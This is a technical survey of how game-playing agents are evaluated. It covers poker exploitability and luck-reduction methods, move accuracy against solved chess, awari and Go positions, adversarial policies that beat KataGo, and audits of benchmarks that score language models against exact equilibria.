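In seven small games, Timbers and colleagues attacked rough approximations of an equilibrium and recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact exploitability. Results in larger games depended on the opponent. The attacker recovered at least 97% against a player that always calls in Leduc, limit hold'em and a no-limit game with four actions. Against a player that always raises, it recovered 99% in Leduc, 89% in limit hold'em and 77% in the no-limit game. The 77% may be too low, because the researchers had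 to divide by an upper limit on the exploitability instead of its exact value.

Training an attacker also shows how hard a weakness is to find, which exact exploitability does not measure. In Leduc, always folding and a rough equilibrium strategy have almost the same exploitability (1 and 1.01), but the attacker took longer to learn to exploit the rough equilibrium strategy.

The hardest poker test was Slumbot, a strong no-limit program. Timbers and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of the 2016 version that Lisý and Bowling had tested.

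| Attack on Slumbot | Winnings (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|
| Local best response, fold or call only | 52 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes | 76 |
| Learned best response, four actions | 126 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 376 |
| Local best response, four actions, last two rounds only | 402 |

All five numbers are valid lower bounds, but only the largest is much use for judging how weak Slumbot is. The learned attacker could have used the same four actions as the most successful attack, yet it missed more than two-thirds of the weakness that attack had already exposed. The same method had recovered at least 94.9% of exploitability in seven small games. That success shows that the method works in principle, but it can't be used to work out how much to correct an estimate in a large game, where a low estimate may simply mean that the attacker is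 weak.

### AIVAT: reducing the effect of luck

Even winnings against a single opponent are hard to measure, because luck dominates short matches. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, yet the result was of only borderline statistical significance.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that removes much of this noise. Suppose a player has an equal chance of getting an ace or a low card, and an evaluator estimates that an ace is worth +4 chips and a low card −2. The average of these estimates is +1, so the evaluator subtracts 3 chips from the player's result after an ace and adds 3 after a low card. If the player wins 5 with the ace and loses 1 with the low card, both adjusted results are 2, which is also the average of the unadjusted results. The adjustment removes the noise even though both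 estimates were a chip too low.

For each such event the correction is

$$k = \mathbb{E}_a[u(a)] - u(o)$$

where $u$ is the estimated value after an event, $o$ is what happened, and the first term is the average over everything that could have happened. The average of $k$ is zero whatever estimates the evaluator uses, so the corrections don't bias the result. AIVAT applies them to the cards and also to the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. It also averages over the other private hands that this player could have held while betting in the same way.

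Burch and colleagues checked AIVAT in Leduc, where they knew the true average. An equilibrium player should win 0.694 chips per hand from an opponent who calls or raises at random, and AIVAT gave 0.691 over 100,000 hands. When both players used the equilibrium that had supplied the value estimates, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% while using only one player's strategy. In no-limit hold'em it cut the standard deviation by about 69%, enough to reach the same confidence with a tenth as many hands. AIVAT is proven to be unbiased in a game of any size, but there is no guarantee of how much noise it will remove, because that depends on how good the value estimates are.

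The proof also assumes that the evaluator chose the estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, violated this assumption deliberately, using 10,000 published hands played by the six-player program Pluribus and human professionals. When they fitted the estimates to those same hands to minimize the noise, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other fitted estimates, they could "prove" either that Pluribus was winning or that it was losing, with *p*-values below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ in both cases. They stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct.

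### Language models against a near-equilibrium player

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, March 2026) used AIVAT to score language models at no-limit hold'em. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, working from a text description of the game with no outside tools. GTO Wizard AI, made by a poker training software company, approximates an equilibrium and had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands.

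| Player | Adjusted for luck | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | −30.4 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | −173.1 |
| Always call | −241.0 | −269.3 |

All figures are in big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat GTO Wizard AI on chips alone, but every model lost after the adjustment. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 is far too large to be luck. The published error margins seem to mix standard errors with 95% intervals, but the top five models are too close to rank under either interpretation.

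These scores measure expected losses to one strong opponent, and Provost and colleagues state that they do not measure exploitability. The benchmark penalises actions that lose chips against an equilibrium player, but not sensible actions chosen in the wrong proportions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock breaks even against an equilibrium player. A player's score can therefore be far lower than its exploitability. Lisý and Bowling calculated that a player who always calls is exploitable for about 5,000 big blinds per 100 hands in this version of the game, but GTO Wizard AI won only 241 per 100 hands from such a player.

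In a Leduc experiment from an earlier version of the learned best-response paper (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), a near-equilibrium strategy beat a trained agent by 0.72 per game, while an exact best response would have won 2.39. The language models' true exploitability may likewise be far above their losses. Provost and colleagues found that, before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could notice the pattern and fold to those re-raises.

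The number of hands required has so far discouraged tests against more opponents. *PokerSkill* (2026), a later study of language models at poker, used only GTO Wizard AI as an opponent. One reason it gives is that no other public opponent offered AIVAT, without which it estimates it would have needed about 30 times as many hands.

Measuring exploitability directly would cost much more. Local best response needs the agent's action probabilities for up to 1,326 possible hands at each decision. GPT-5.4 cost about 38 cents per hand in the benchmark, so an attacker that considered a single bet size could cost around $500 per hand. For agents that are slow to query, Timbers and colleagues suggest training a second network to imitate the agent and using the imitation during the attacker's search, which would also cost less here. The attacker would still have to play the real agent at the end, but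 its average winnings would be a valid lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

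## Board games: solved positions as a check on strong programs

In 2000 two programs, Marvin and Softwari, played an eight-game match of awari, an African game of sowing and capturing stones. Observers expected almost perfect play, and Marvin won by 4.5 points to 3.5. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) computed the result of best play from all 889 billion positions and used these results to check the moves in the match. Softwari had chosen a best move 87% of the time and Marvin 82%, even though Marvin won the match. Marvin won the deciding game despite making 13 wrong moves in it.

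Eight games are too few to show which program was better. They also could not show how far both were from perfect play, because the programs made equally many mistakes and often failed to punish each other's. Romein and Bal estimate that either program would lose to their solution by about 27 stones to 21. Awari has no hidden information, so a solution can be used to grade each move separately, as in Connect Four. Solved board games are therefore useful for testing whether a program that beats every opponent also plays well.

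### Three tests of one agent

Ahmad and colleagues studied this question using a program in the style of AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to learn chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. In such a program, a neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search guided by the network then simulates many continuations and usually picks the move it tried most often. The network trains on the results of the games, and the cycle repeats.

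The test game was a small version of Chinese checkers, in which each player moves three pieces across a 4 × 4 board to the opposite corner. It has 320,320 states, of which 10,868 cannot arise in legal play, and the first player wins with best play. Ahmad and colleagues defined one measure for each of the three senses of "solved".

| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The agent plays itself | The first player won every game by the 12th of 50 training rounds |
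| Weak | The agent moves first and faces every possible sequence of replies | It won about 98% of the lines |
| Strong | The agent evaluates every state and chooses a move | It was nearly perfect in states its own play can reach, but less accurate over all states |

The 98% is less impressive given that the same search with an untrained network won 88.6% of the lines, presumably because most of the possible replies are bad. The agent won 98.0% of the lines after 20 rounds of training and 97.6% after 40, so the extra training did not close the gap. If the agent always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who knows one of the lines it fails to win can deny it the win in every game.

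On the third measure, the agent's results against opponents diverged from its accuracy over all positions. After 40 rounds of training, the agent's own moves limited its games to 25,236 states, about 8% of the legal ones. No opponent could take it to any other state from the starting position, so even a test against every possible opponent would have missed its mistakes in the other 92%. Those mistakes matter to someone who wants to know whether the agent understands the game, or who plans to start it from unusual positions, but not to someone who only wants to win from the start.

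### Chess endings

Chess is unsolved, but exact tables exist for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses them to define an error as a move that worsens the result a player would get with best play on both sides, such as one that turns a win into a draw. A move that only delays a win is not an error. By this standard, even the world's best players make a noticeable number of errors in these simple-looking positions.

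Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. They used every three- and four-piece position in the endings they chose where the choice of move could change the result. With a search of 400 simulations, the program made no errors with three pieces and 714 errors in 20.6 million positions with four. Its errors per million positions varied a great deal by type of ending:

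| Pieces besides the kings | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 104 | 0 |
| Pawn against queen | 1,419 | 3 |
| Queen against queen | 1,496 | 18 |
| Queen against rook | 2,539 | 29 |
| Pawn against rook | 2,398 | 36 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,412 | 89 |

The average also doesn't show where the errors occur. In queen against rook, the network alone made errors in about 2% of drawn positions, which are rare in that ending, and in only 0.15% of won ones. When Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to the win or loss, they found that the network made more errors at distances that few positions share. This is probably because few such positions came up in its training, but they did not check the training games.

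Errors became more common with more pieces. In Haque's thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), the error rate with 1,600 simulations was zero for three pieces, 0.0004% for four and 0.0278% for five. This trend is a poor basis for predicting the error rate with the 32 pieces of a full game, because the five-piece figure comes from a sample of a single ending, queen and rook against queen, which may just be hard.

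A later study suggests that adding a piece sometimes changes the error rate only slightly. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, found that Leela's network alone erred in 1.17% of won positions with a rook against a pawn. Adding a bishop to the stronger side raised this to 1.29%, and adding a knight instead raised it to 1.78%.

Sadmine and colleagues also compared Leela with Stockfish, a leading chess program of a different design, with both set to a rating of 2850. In won positions with rook against rook, Stockfish's network erred seven times as often as Leela's (1.63% against 0.23%). With queen and bishop against a pawn, Leela's network erred almost three times as often as Stockfish's (1.14% against 0.40%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ratings describe whole programs and the error rates come from networks without search. But it illustrates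 how programs with the same rating can have very different weaknesses.

### An imperfect engine as judge

The tables cover only the end of a chess game, so to grade whole games, evaluators use a strong program's evaluations in place of the right answers. Guid and Bratko did this in 2006 with games from world championship matches. They had Crafty search 12 plies ahead (a ply is one player's move) and compared its evaluation of each move played with its evaluation of the move it preferred. A champion's score was the average difference, measured in pawns. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the smallest average difference and ranked first.

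Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that this method measures who played most like Crafty. Crafty would give itself a perfect score and a much stronger program a worse one. Riis cited a bishop move that Garry Kasparov played against Nigel Short, which may have been the only way to win. Crafty marked it down by more than two pawns and did not rank it among its 20 best moves. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* likewise describes Crafty at this depth as clearly inferior to the champions, and warns that the method favours quiet players over those who seek complications.

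Riis's second objection would apply even to a perfect judge. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play, but against a human, some of those moves are much better because they make the human more likely to err. The Chinese checkers agent had a similar problem. Once it had learned that the second player always loses, its games shrank to about five turns, apparently because it rated all its moves as second player equally bad and stopped resisting.

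Guid and Bratko answered the first objection with a formula, in a reply published beside Riis's review. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability $p$, the engine finds it with probability $p_c$, and each position has $n$ inferior moves that are equally likely as mistakes. The engine credits the player when both find the best move or both make the same mistake:

$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}$$

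Suppose three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in positions with one best move and ten inferior ones, and an engine finds it 70% of the time. Scored against the engine's choices, the players get 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These scores are far too low, but they rank the players correctly.

According to the formula, the order stays right whenever $p_c$ is greater than $1/(n+1)$. With ten inferior moves, an engine that finds the best move only 10% of the time would therefore still rank the players correctly, given enough positions. This is implausible, and it follows from assuming that the engine's mistakes are independent of the players' choices, which Riis disputed. Suppose the first player finds the best move 90% of the time and the second 80%, but the engine recognises only 60% of the first player's best moves, because many of them are deep, and 75% of the second player's.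 Ignoring cases where the engine and a player make the same mistake, the engine credits the first player with 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% and the second with 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

Guid and Bratko, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, describe two later studies in which they changed the search depth and the engine. Crafty placed Capablanca at the top, Steinitz at the bottom and Max Euwe near the bottom at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, also put these three in the same order at every depth. The order was less stable among players with similar scores. Crafty placed Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at all depths, while Rybka 3 did the opposite and also gave Bobby Fischer a much better result than Crafty had.

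The scores themselves changed with search depth, and the two versions of Rybka gave averages considerably different from those of Crafty and Shredder. Guid and Bratko give an example from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, in which ten programs or versions, all searching 12 plies, evaluated the same position at between −0.35 and +0.20 pawns. A figure such as "Kasparov loses an eighth of a pawn per move" therefore depends on the engine as well as on Kasparov's play.

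So an imperfect judge can roughly rank players who are far apart in strength, but it cannot establish their absolute level. Even the ranking may be wrong, because engines that agree may share a bias. If all four programs find quiet positions easier to evaluate, all four will favour Capablanca. Guid and Bratko say that his score should be read in light of his preference for simple positions. A partial check would be to rank players by their errors in endings with exact tables, have the engine rank them on the same positions without the tables, and compare the two rankings. That would catch an engine that judges endings badly, but it would not test much of how the engine judges attacks like Kasparov's.

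### Beating the superhuman Go program

Go programs passed the best humans years ago, so results against people can no longer show their limits. KataGo is the strongest publicly available program. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested it on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve. On 22 hard puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, KataGo chose a right move 73.6% of the time with a search of 100 *visits*, or simulations. On 126 positions from perfectly played continuations of some of the puzzles, it scored 98.3%. In matches against the solver from these positions, it won 90.8% of the games it started from a winning position. More search helped at first but then made the stronger network's results worse.

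The gap between 73.6% and 98.3% comes entirely from the choice of positions. Accuracy depends on which positions an evaluator can grade, just as a win rate depends on the opponent pool. The solver works only where most of the stones and territory are already safe, and KataGo's worst known weakness is judging whether stones are safe.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found that weakness by training a program, the *adversary*, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict replies, much like the learned best response in poker. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ends the game. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against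 the patched program.

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
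| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move, and 10 million visits can take over an hour per move. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an opponent that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits averages 0.946 per game. The value of the game is 0 when the players alternate colours, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is close to the maximum of 1.

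As with the poker programs, the effort needed to find the weakness matters. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Once found, the weakness was easy to exploit. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. No set of ratings can predict all three results, because a rating gives each player a single number. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness. Years of results against many skilled opponents therefore put no useful limit on how badly it could lose.

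### Whether defences hold

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developers' own defence, after more than twice as much training. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was a different type of network. KataGo's network builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring, so they trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant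 points directly.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Wins by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used some version of the ring. A separate adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 program by exploiting an unrelated weakness, in which the program gave away two stones for no reason. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. This makes the type of network an unlikely cause of the weakness to the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its weaknesses.

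The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original KataGo had lost almost every game at 4,096. Defending against a fixed attack also took little computing power. After nine rounds, the program could beat all eight earlier adversaries, and an evaluator who tested it only against those would have called it secure. The ninth adversary, trained against the finished program using about a quarter as much computing power as the program, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. An evaluator therefore has to train a new attacker against a defence to test it.

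## Language models scored against exact equilibria

In a small game, a computer can find an equilibrium exactly, so an evaluator can compare a language model's play with a known target without training an attacker. The comparison is still misleading if the evaluator solved a different game from the one the models played, or recorded moves that the models never made. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, report both faults in their own benchmark. In February 2026 they ran 1,855 games among seven language models. They published the results, then checked them against the raw transcripts and withdrew most of their main findings.

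### The wrong target

In Strategic Claim, one of the benchmark's five games, both players privately get a random number from 1 to 6. Each player claims a number at least as high as their own and sets a threshold from 1 to 7. If the opponent's claim reaches the threshold, the player challenges it. A game has ten rounds, and each round scores as follows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| One claim is higher | 3 to the player who made it |
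| The claims are equal | 1 each |
| A player challenges a bluff | 4 to the challenger, −4 to the bluffer |
| A player challenges an honest claim | −2 to the challenger, 2 to the honest player |

An exact solver found an equilibrium in which a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 (each with equal probability), and everyone else is honest. A claim of 6 then comes from a real 6 with probability 1/6 and from a bluffing 1 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, so a third of such claims are bluffs. On average, challenging one earns

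$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 4 - \tfrac{2}{3}\times 2 = 0$$

points, so nobody gains by challenging more or less often. The same is true for claims of 3, 4 and 5. In turn, players challenge just often enough that a bluffer's claim earns an average of 0.25 points whether it is 3, 4, 5 or 6, while an honest claim of 1 or 2 earns nothing.

Players with a 1 or a 2 therefore always bluff, and players with a 3 never do. The bluff rate is 1/3 among all players and 2/3 among players with a 3 or lower. Pechon-Elkins and Chun call the second figure the conditional rate.

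The first version of the paper gave 0.340 as the conditional rate. That number came from a formal model with different payoffs, in which the claimed number itself earned points and catching a bluff earned 3 instead of 4. In that model, a player with a value $v$ of 3 or lower bluffs with probability $2/(8-v)$, and the average over the three values is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{7}+\tfrac{2}{6}+\tfrac{2}{5}\right) \approx 0.340$$

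The models played a different game, in which a best response to this strategy earns about 1.05 points per round more than the strategy earns against itself. That is a large gap in a game worth 1.375 points per round at equilibrium.

The corrected target also needs some care because the game is not quite zero-sum. The players' points add up to 3 in most rounds but to 2 after a tie, so the guarantees for equilibrium play in zero-sum games do not strictly apply. There may also be other equilibria with different bluff rates, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun do not claim that theirs is the only one.

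They had made a similar mistake with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. The first version scored the models against constant defection, which is the standard prediction when both players know which round is the last, but the prompts never stated the game's length.

### Moves that no model made

The first version also reported that the models' bluffing converged to within 4% of the 0.340 target. The recorded rate fell to 0.344 in the last two rounds, but a fault in the data caused most of that fall.

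Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the model's hidden reasoning. Some models used up the limit before answering and returned nothing. The parser, which reads the move from each reply, then recorded a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5. It did this for 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's 1,280.

A claim of 1 can never be a bluff. The last two rounds include 806 recorded decisions by players with a 3 or lower. The models answered in 538 of these and bluffed in about 277, a rate of 51.5%. The other 268 were empty replies that the parser recorded as honest claims. Including them lowers the bluff rate to 34.4% (277/806).

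In the prisoner's dilemma, the parser recorded an empty reply as a defection. This affected 78% of Kimi K2's moves, and the first version credited the model with strategic timing. In an auction game, the parser replaced unusable answers with a bid of half the item's value, which happens to be the equilibrium bid. Kimi K2 therefore looked almost perfect, although it gave no usable answer 88.8% of the time.

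The empty replies also distorted the ratings of models that had answered properly, because the parser was choosing moves for some of their opponents. In Strategic Claim, those models' ratings were 43 to 176 points too high. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 626 points to 136 after Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the invalid data. They also withdrew their headline result, a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at predicting a partner's confidence. Only four models had valid data for both skills, and with four models even a perfect correlation would not be statistically significant on the test they used.

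Similar faults occur outside games. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that limited GPT-5.4's answers to five tokens, below the service's minimum. The service rejected all 2,189 requests, the test stored the error messages as answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports a trial of 11 models on one prompt. Eight gave invalid output with a limit of 1,500 tokens, and all 11 gave valid output with a limit of 8,000. An evaluator would probably question a score of 0.3%, but a parser that fills gaps with legal moves can produce scores that look normal.

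### The right rate for the wrong reasons

Even with valid data and the correct target, a model can match an equilibrium's overall bluff rate while playing very differently from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 73% of the time with a 3 or lower, fairly close to the equilibrium rate of 2/3. But it bluffed on 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s, while the equilibrium strategy is to bluff on every 1 and 2 and never on a 3. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tried to predict the models' choices in held-out games. For every model with reliable data, its usual bluff rate alone predicted those choices at least as well as any equilibrium-based theory they tried.

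Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found a more extreme case in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the symmetric version, both players should choose each option half the time. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose each option about half the time overall, but only because Foster put each option first in the prompt equally often. In at least 348 of 360 replies, each model chose whichever option came first.

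Foster then raised the first player's prize for matching on one option. At equilibrium this should not change how that player chooses, because the player's mix has to keep the *opponent* indifferent. With the largest prize, all six models chose that option at least 95% of the time. In all 20 replies that Foster sampled from Claude Haiku as the second player, it calculated the equilibrium but then argued for a single choice. Those replies would have earned full marks on a game theory quiz. Given a random-number tool, Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna left an opponent no measurable profit, but an opponent could still profit against the other four models.

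The wording of a game can also change a model's bluff rate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play Strategic Claim against themselves under three descriptions of the same rules. The first version reported that rewording stopped all bluffing, but the analysis program had looked for data in a field that the reworded games lacked, and it had reported the missing values as zeros. The corrected rates, for players with a 3 or lower, are:

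| Description | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Payoffs only | 0.65 | 0.58 |

GPT-4o-mini would look cautious under the original description and aggressive under the other two. The cause is unclear, because only the original used the word "bluff" and only the other two showed the range of legal claims for the player's current number. With ten games per description, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

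### Scoring every decision

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, avoid some of these problems by comparing models with an equilibrium at each decision. They tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. The games were Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and small versions of Goofspiel (a card game of simultaneous bids), Liar's Dice (bids about hidden dice) and Dark Hex (Hex with the opponent's stones hidden). Each model played 10,000 hands of each game against each of four opponents: a player that always bets, a program trained by self-play, an equilibrium player, and a program that plays the best response to an equilibrium player.

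After each move, Kingston and colleagues used a separate prompt to have the model give a probability for each possible hidden state, such as each card the opponent might hold. They call these probabilities the *stated belief* and compared them with the *equilibrium posterior*, the probabilities that follow from Bayes' rule if the opponent plays the equilibrium.

For example, the first player in Kuhn poker bets with a king three times as often as with a jack at equilibrium, and never bets with a queen. If that player bets, an opponent holding the queen should think there is a 75% chance of a king and a 25% chance of a jack. Suppose a model says 50% for each. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences:

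$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.50-0.75| + |0.50-0.25|\right) = 0.25$$

This is the amount of probability the model would have to move to match the posterior. It is 0 when the two beliefs are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

A second score measures whether the action is a best response to the model's own stated belief. If each card has a 50% chance, calling averages 0 because it wins or loses 2 chips equally often, while folding loses 1. A model that states this belief and then folds is inconsistent. Folding would still be acceptable at equilibrium, where the chance of a king is 75% and calling also loses 1 chip on average.

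Kingston and colleagues report these scores by *cell*, meaning one model in one game against one opponent. They withhold a cell's belief score if it fails what they call an admissibility gate. A cell fails if it has fewer than 30 usable answers, if the program cannot match the stated belief to the posterior, if the model kept the same action and stated belief across different prompts while the posterior changed, or if the model never saw different prompts. The last problem is common in Goofspiel and Dark Hex, which have no chance events. A model that always gives its most likely reply can play almost the same game 10,000 times against a predictable opponent, and the repeats add almost no information.

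The gate withheld 57 of 180 belief scores, all in those two games. On the rest, the models' stated beliefs were on average 0.250 to 0.288 from the equilibrium posterior. Giving every possibility equal probability would have been 0.342 to 0.353 away. Repeating the correct starting probabilities without ever updating them would have been 0.167 to 0.180 away, closer than any of the models. At decisions after the opponent had acted, the models were about as far off as a player who never updates.

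The models' actions were best responses to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves. Part of the mismatch between beliefs and actions may come from the prompts, because the belief prompt assumed an unexploitable opponent and the action prompt did not describe one.

Even when a language model's answers are inaccurate, its internal activations may also contain better information. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear models to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the activations of three other open models. In four of five tests, these predictions were more accurate than the language models' answers. In repeated two-choice games, a best response to the predictions would have earned more than the language model's actual play about 95% of the time.

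Kingston and colleagues also checked whether each model's action depended on the state of the game. They could test this in 38 cells, where the equilibrium player's most likely action changed with the state and the model saw enough variety. The model's action never changed in 10 of these cells, changed at some decisions in 20, and always changed in 8. Eight of the 10 cells with no change were Mistral in Leduc poker and OLMo in Kuhn poker, each against all four opponents. For a given set of legal moves, these models always made the same one, whatever card they held. The gate does not catch this, because it withholds a score only if the stated belief is constant too, so Kingston and colleagues looked separately at cells where the action mostly did respond to the state. In those cells, agreement with the stated belief was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4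 below for OLMo.

The constant actions depend partly on temperature. The main results use temperature 0, at which a model always gives its most likely reply. At temperature 0.2, which adds a little randomness, the number of cells with a constant action fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50, including cells where the equilibrium player's action was also constant. OLMo's constant play in Kuhn poker disappeared, but the belief scores hardly changed.

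Kingston and colleagues tested three small models, none of them reasoning models, with one prompt format, so they make no claim about language models in general. The models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the study is more useful as a test of the method than as a measure of what language models can do.

### Equilibrium against weak opponents

An equilibrium is a poor target when the opponent does not play one. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker always bets. The bet reveals nothing about their card, so an opponent with a queen should assign a 50% probability each to the king and the jack, and should call. The scoring described above would mark this correct belief as 0.25 away from the target. It would also treat folding as no worse than calling, although folding loses an average of 1 chip more per hand than calling does.

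Models can do well against weak opponents and still lose to an equilibrium player. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, lost to a near-equilibrium poker program but beat two of three trained programs that do not play an equilibrium. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), language models played rock-paper-scissors against two bots that followed predictable rules. They finished ahead of one and behind the other, even though a player who worked out the rules could have beaten both.

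Kingston and colleagues tried to measure whether agents learn to take such opportunities by comparing their results in the first 1,000 hands with those in the next 1,000. The measure gave no clear reading for any of the language models. The researchers then tested it on a program built to adapt. Against the player that always bets in Kuhn poker, the program's winnings rose from 0.14 chips per hand in the first 100 hands to 0.34 afterwards. The measure barely registered this, because nearly all the learning happened early in the first 1,000 hands. Without that test, the researchers might have taken the unclear readings as evidence that the language models do not adapt.

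Adapting to an opponent can also increase losses. Against the equilibrium player in Leduc poker, the same program's losses grew from 0.09 to 0.26 chips per hand, because it had learned a misleading model of its opponent and its replies were exploitable. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent to exploit mistakes and reports both the agent's results against an equilibrium player and its winnings from each weak opponent as a share of what a best response would win. The second measure does not require an equilibrium, so an evaluator could estimate it roughly in an unsolved game by training a strong reply to each weak opponent.

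### Which checks need a solver

| Check | Needs a solved game? |
|---|---|
| Does the recorded move match the model's raw answer? | No |
| Does the action change when the situation does? | No, but a solution shows where it should |
| Does the action stay the same when only the wording changes? | No |
| Do results improve against a fixed opponent? | No |
| Is the stated belief close to the true hidden state? | No, because whoever runs the game knows it |
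| Is the stated belief close to the equilibrium posterior? | Yes |
| Is the action a best response to the stated belief? | Usually, to value the moves that follow |
| Does the bluff rate match the equilibrium's? | Yes |

Checking the raw answers comes first because all the other scores depend on it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move as valid only if it matches the move they can recover from the model's reply.

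It is easy to measure whether a model changes its action with the situation, but harder to judge whether it should without the game's solution. In 8 of the 46 cells that Kingston and colleagues could test, the equilibrium player's most likely action never changed either, so a constant action was not a fault. In an unsolved game, the evaluator has to construct pairs of situations in which the right action plainly differs, such as an auction where an item is worth more than the asking price and one where it is worthless.

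*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed that when nobody knows the right answer, evaluators can check whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. One such check is whether the model's answer stays the same when the wording changes. These tests are fair only if the change adds no relevant information. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an older experiment in which GPT-4 never cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma between business executives but cooperated about 99% of the time when the players were friends. The switch is not clearly a mistake, because friendship is a reason to expect cooperation even when the payoffs are identical. Reversing the order of the options is a cleaner test, because the order gives the player no relevant information. This reversal changed 19% to 27% of the decisions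 of the three models that Kingston and colleagues tested.

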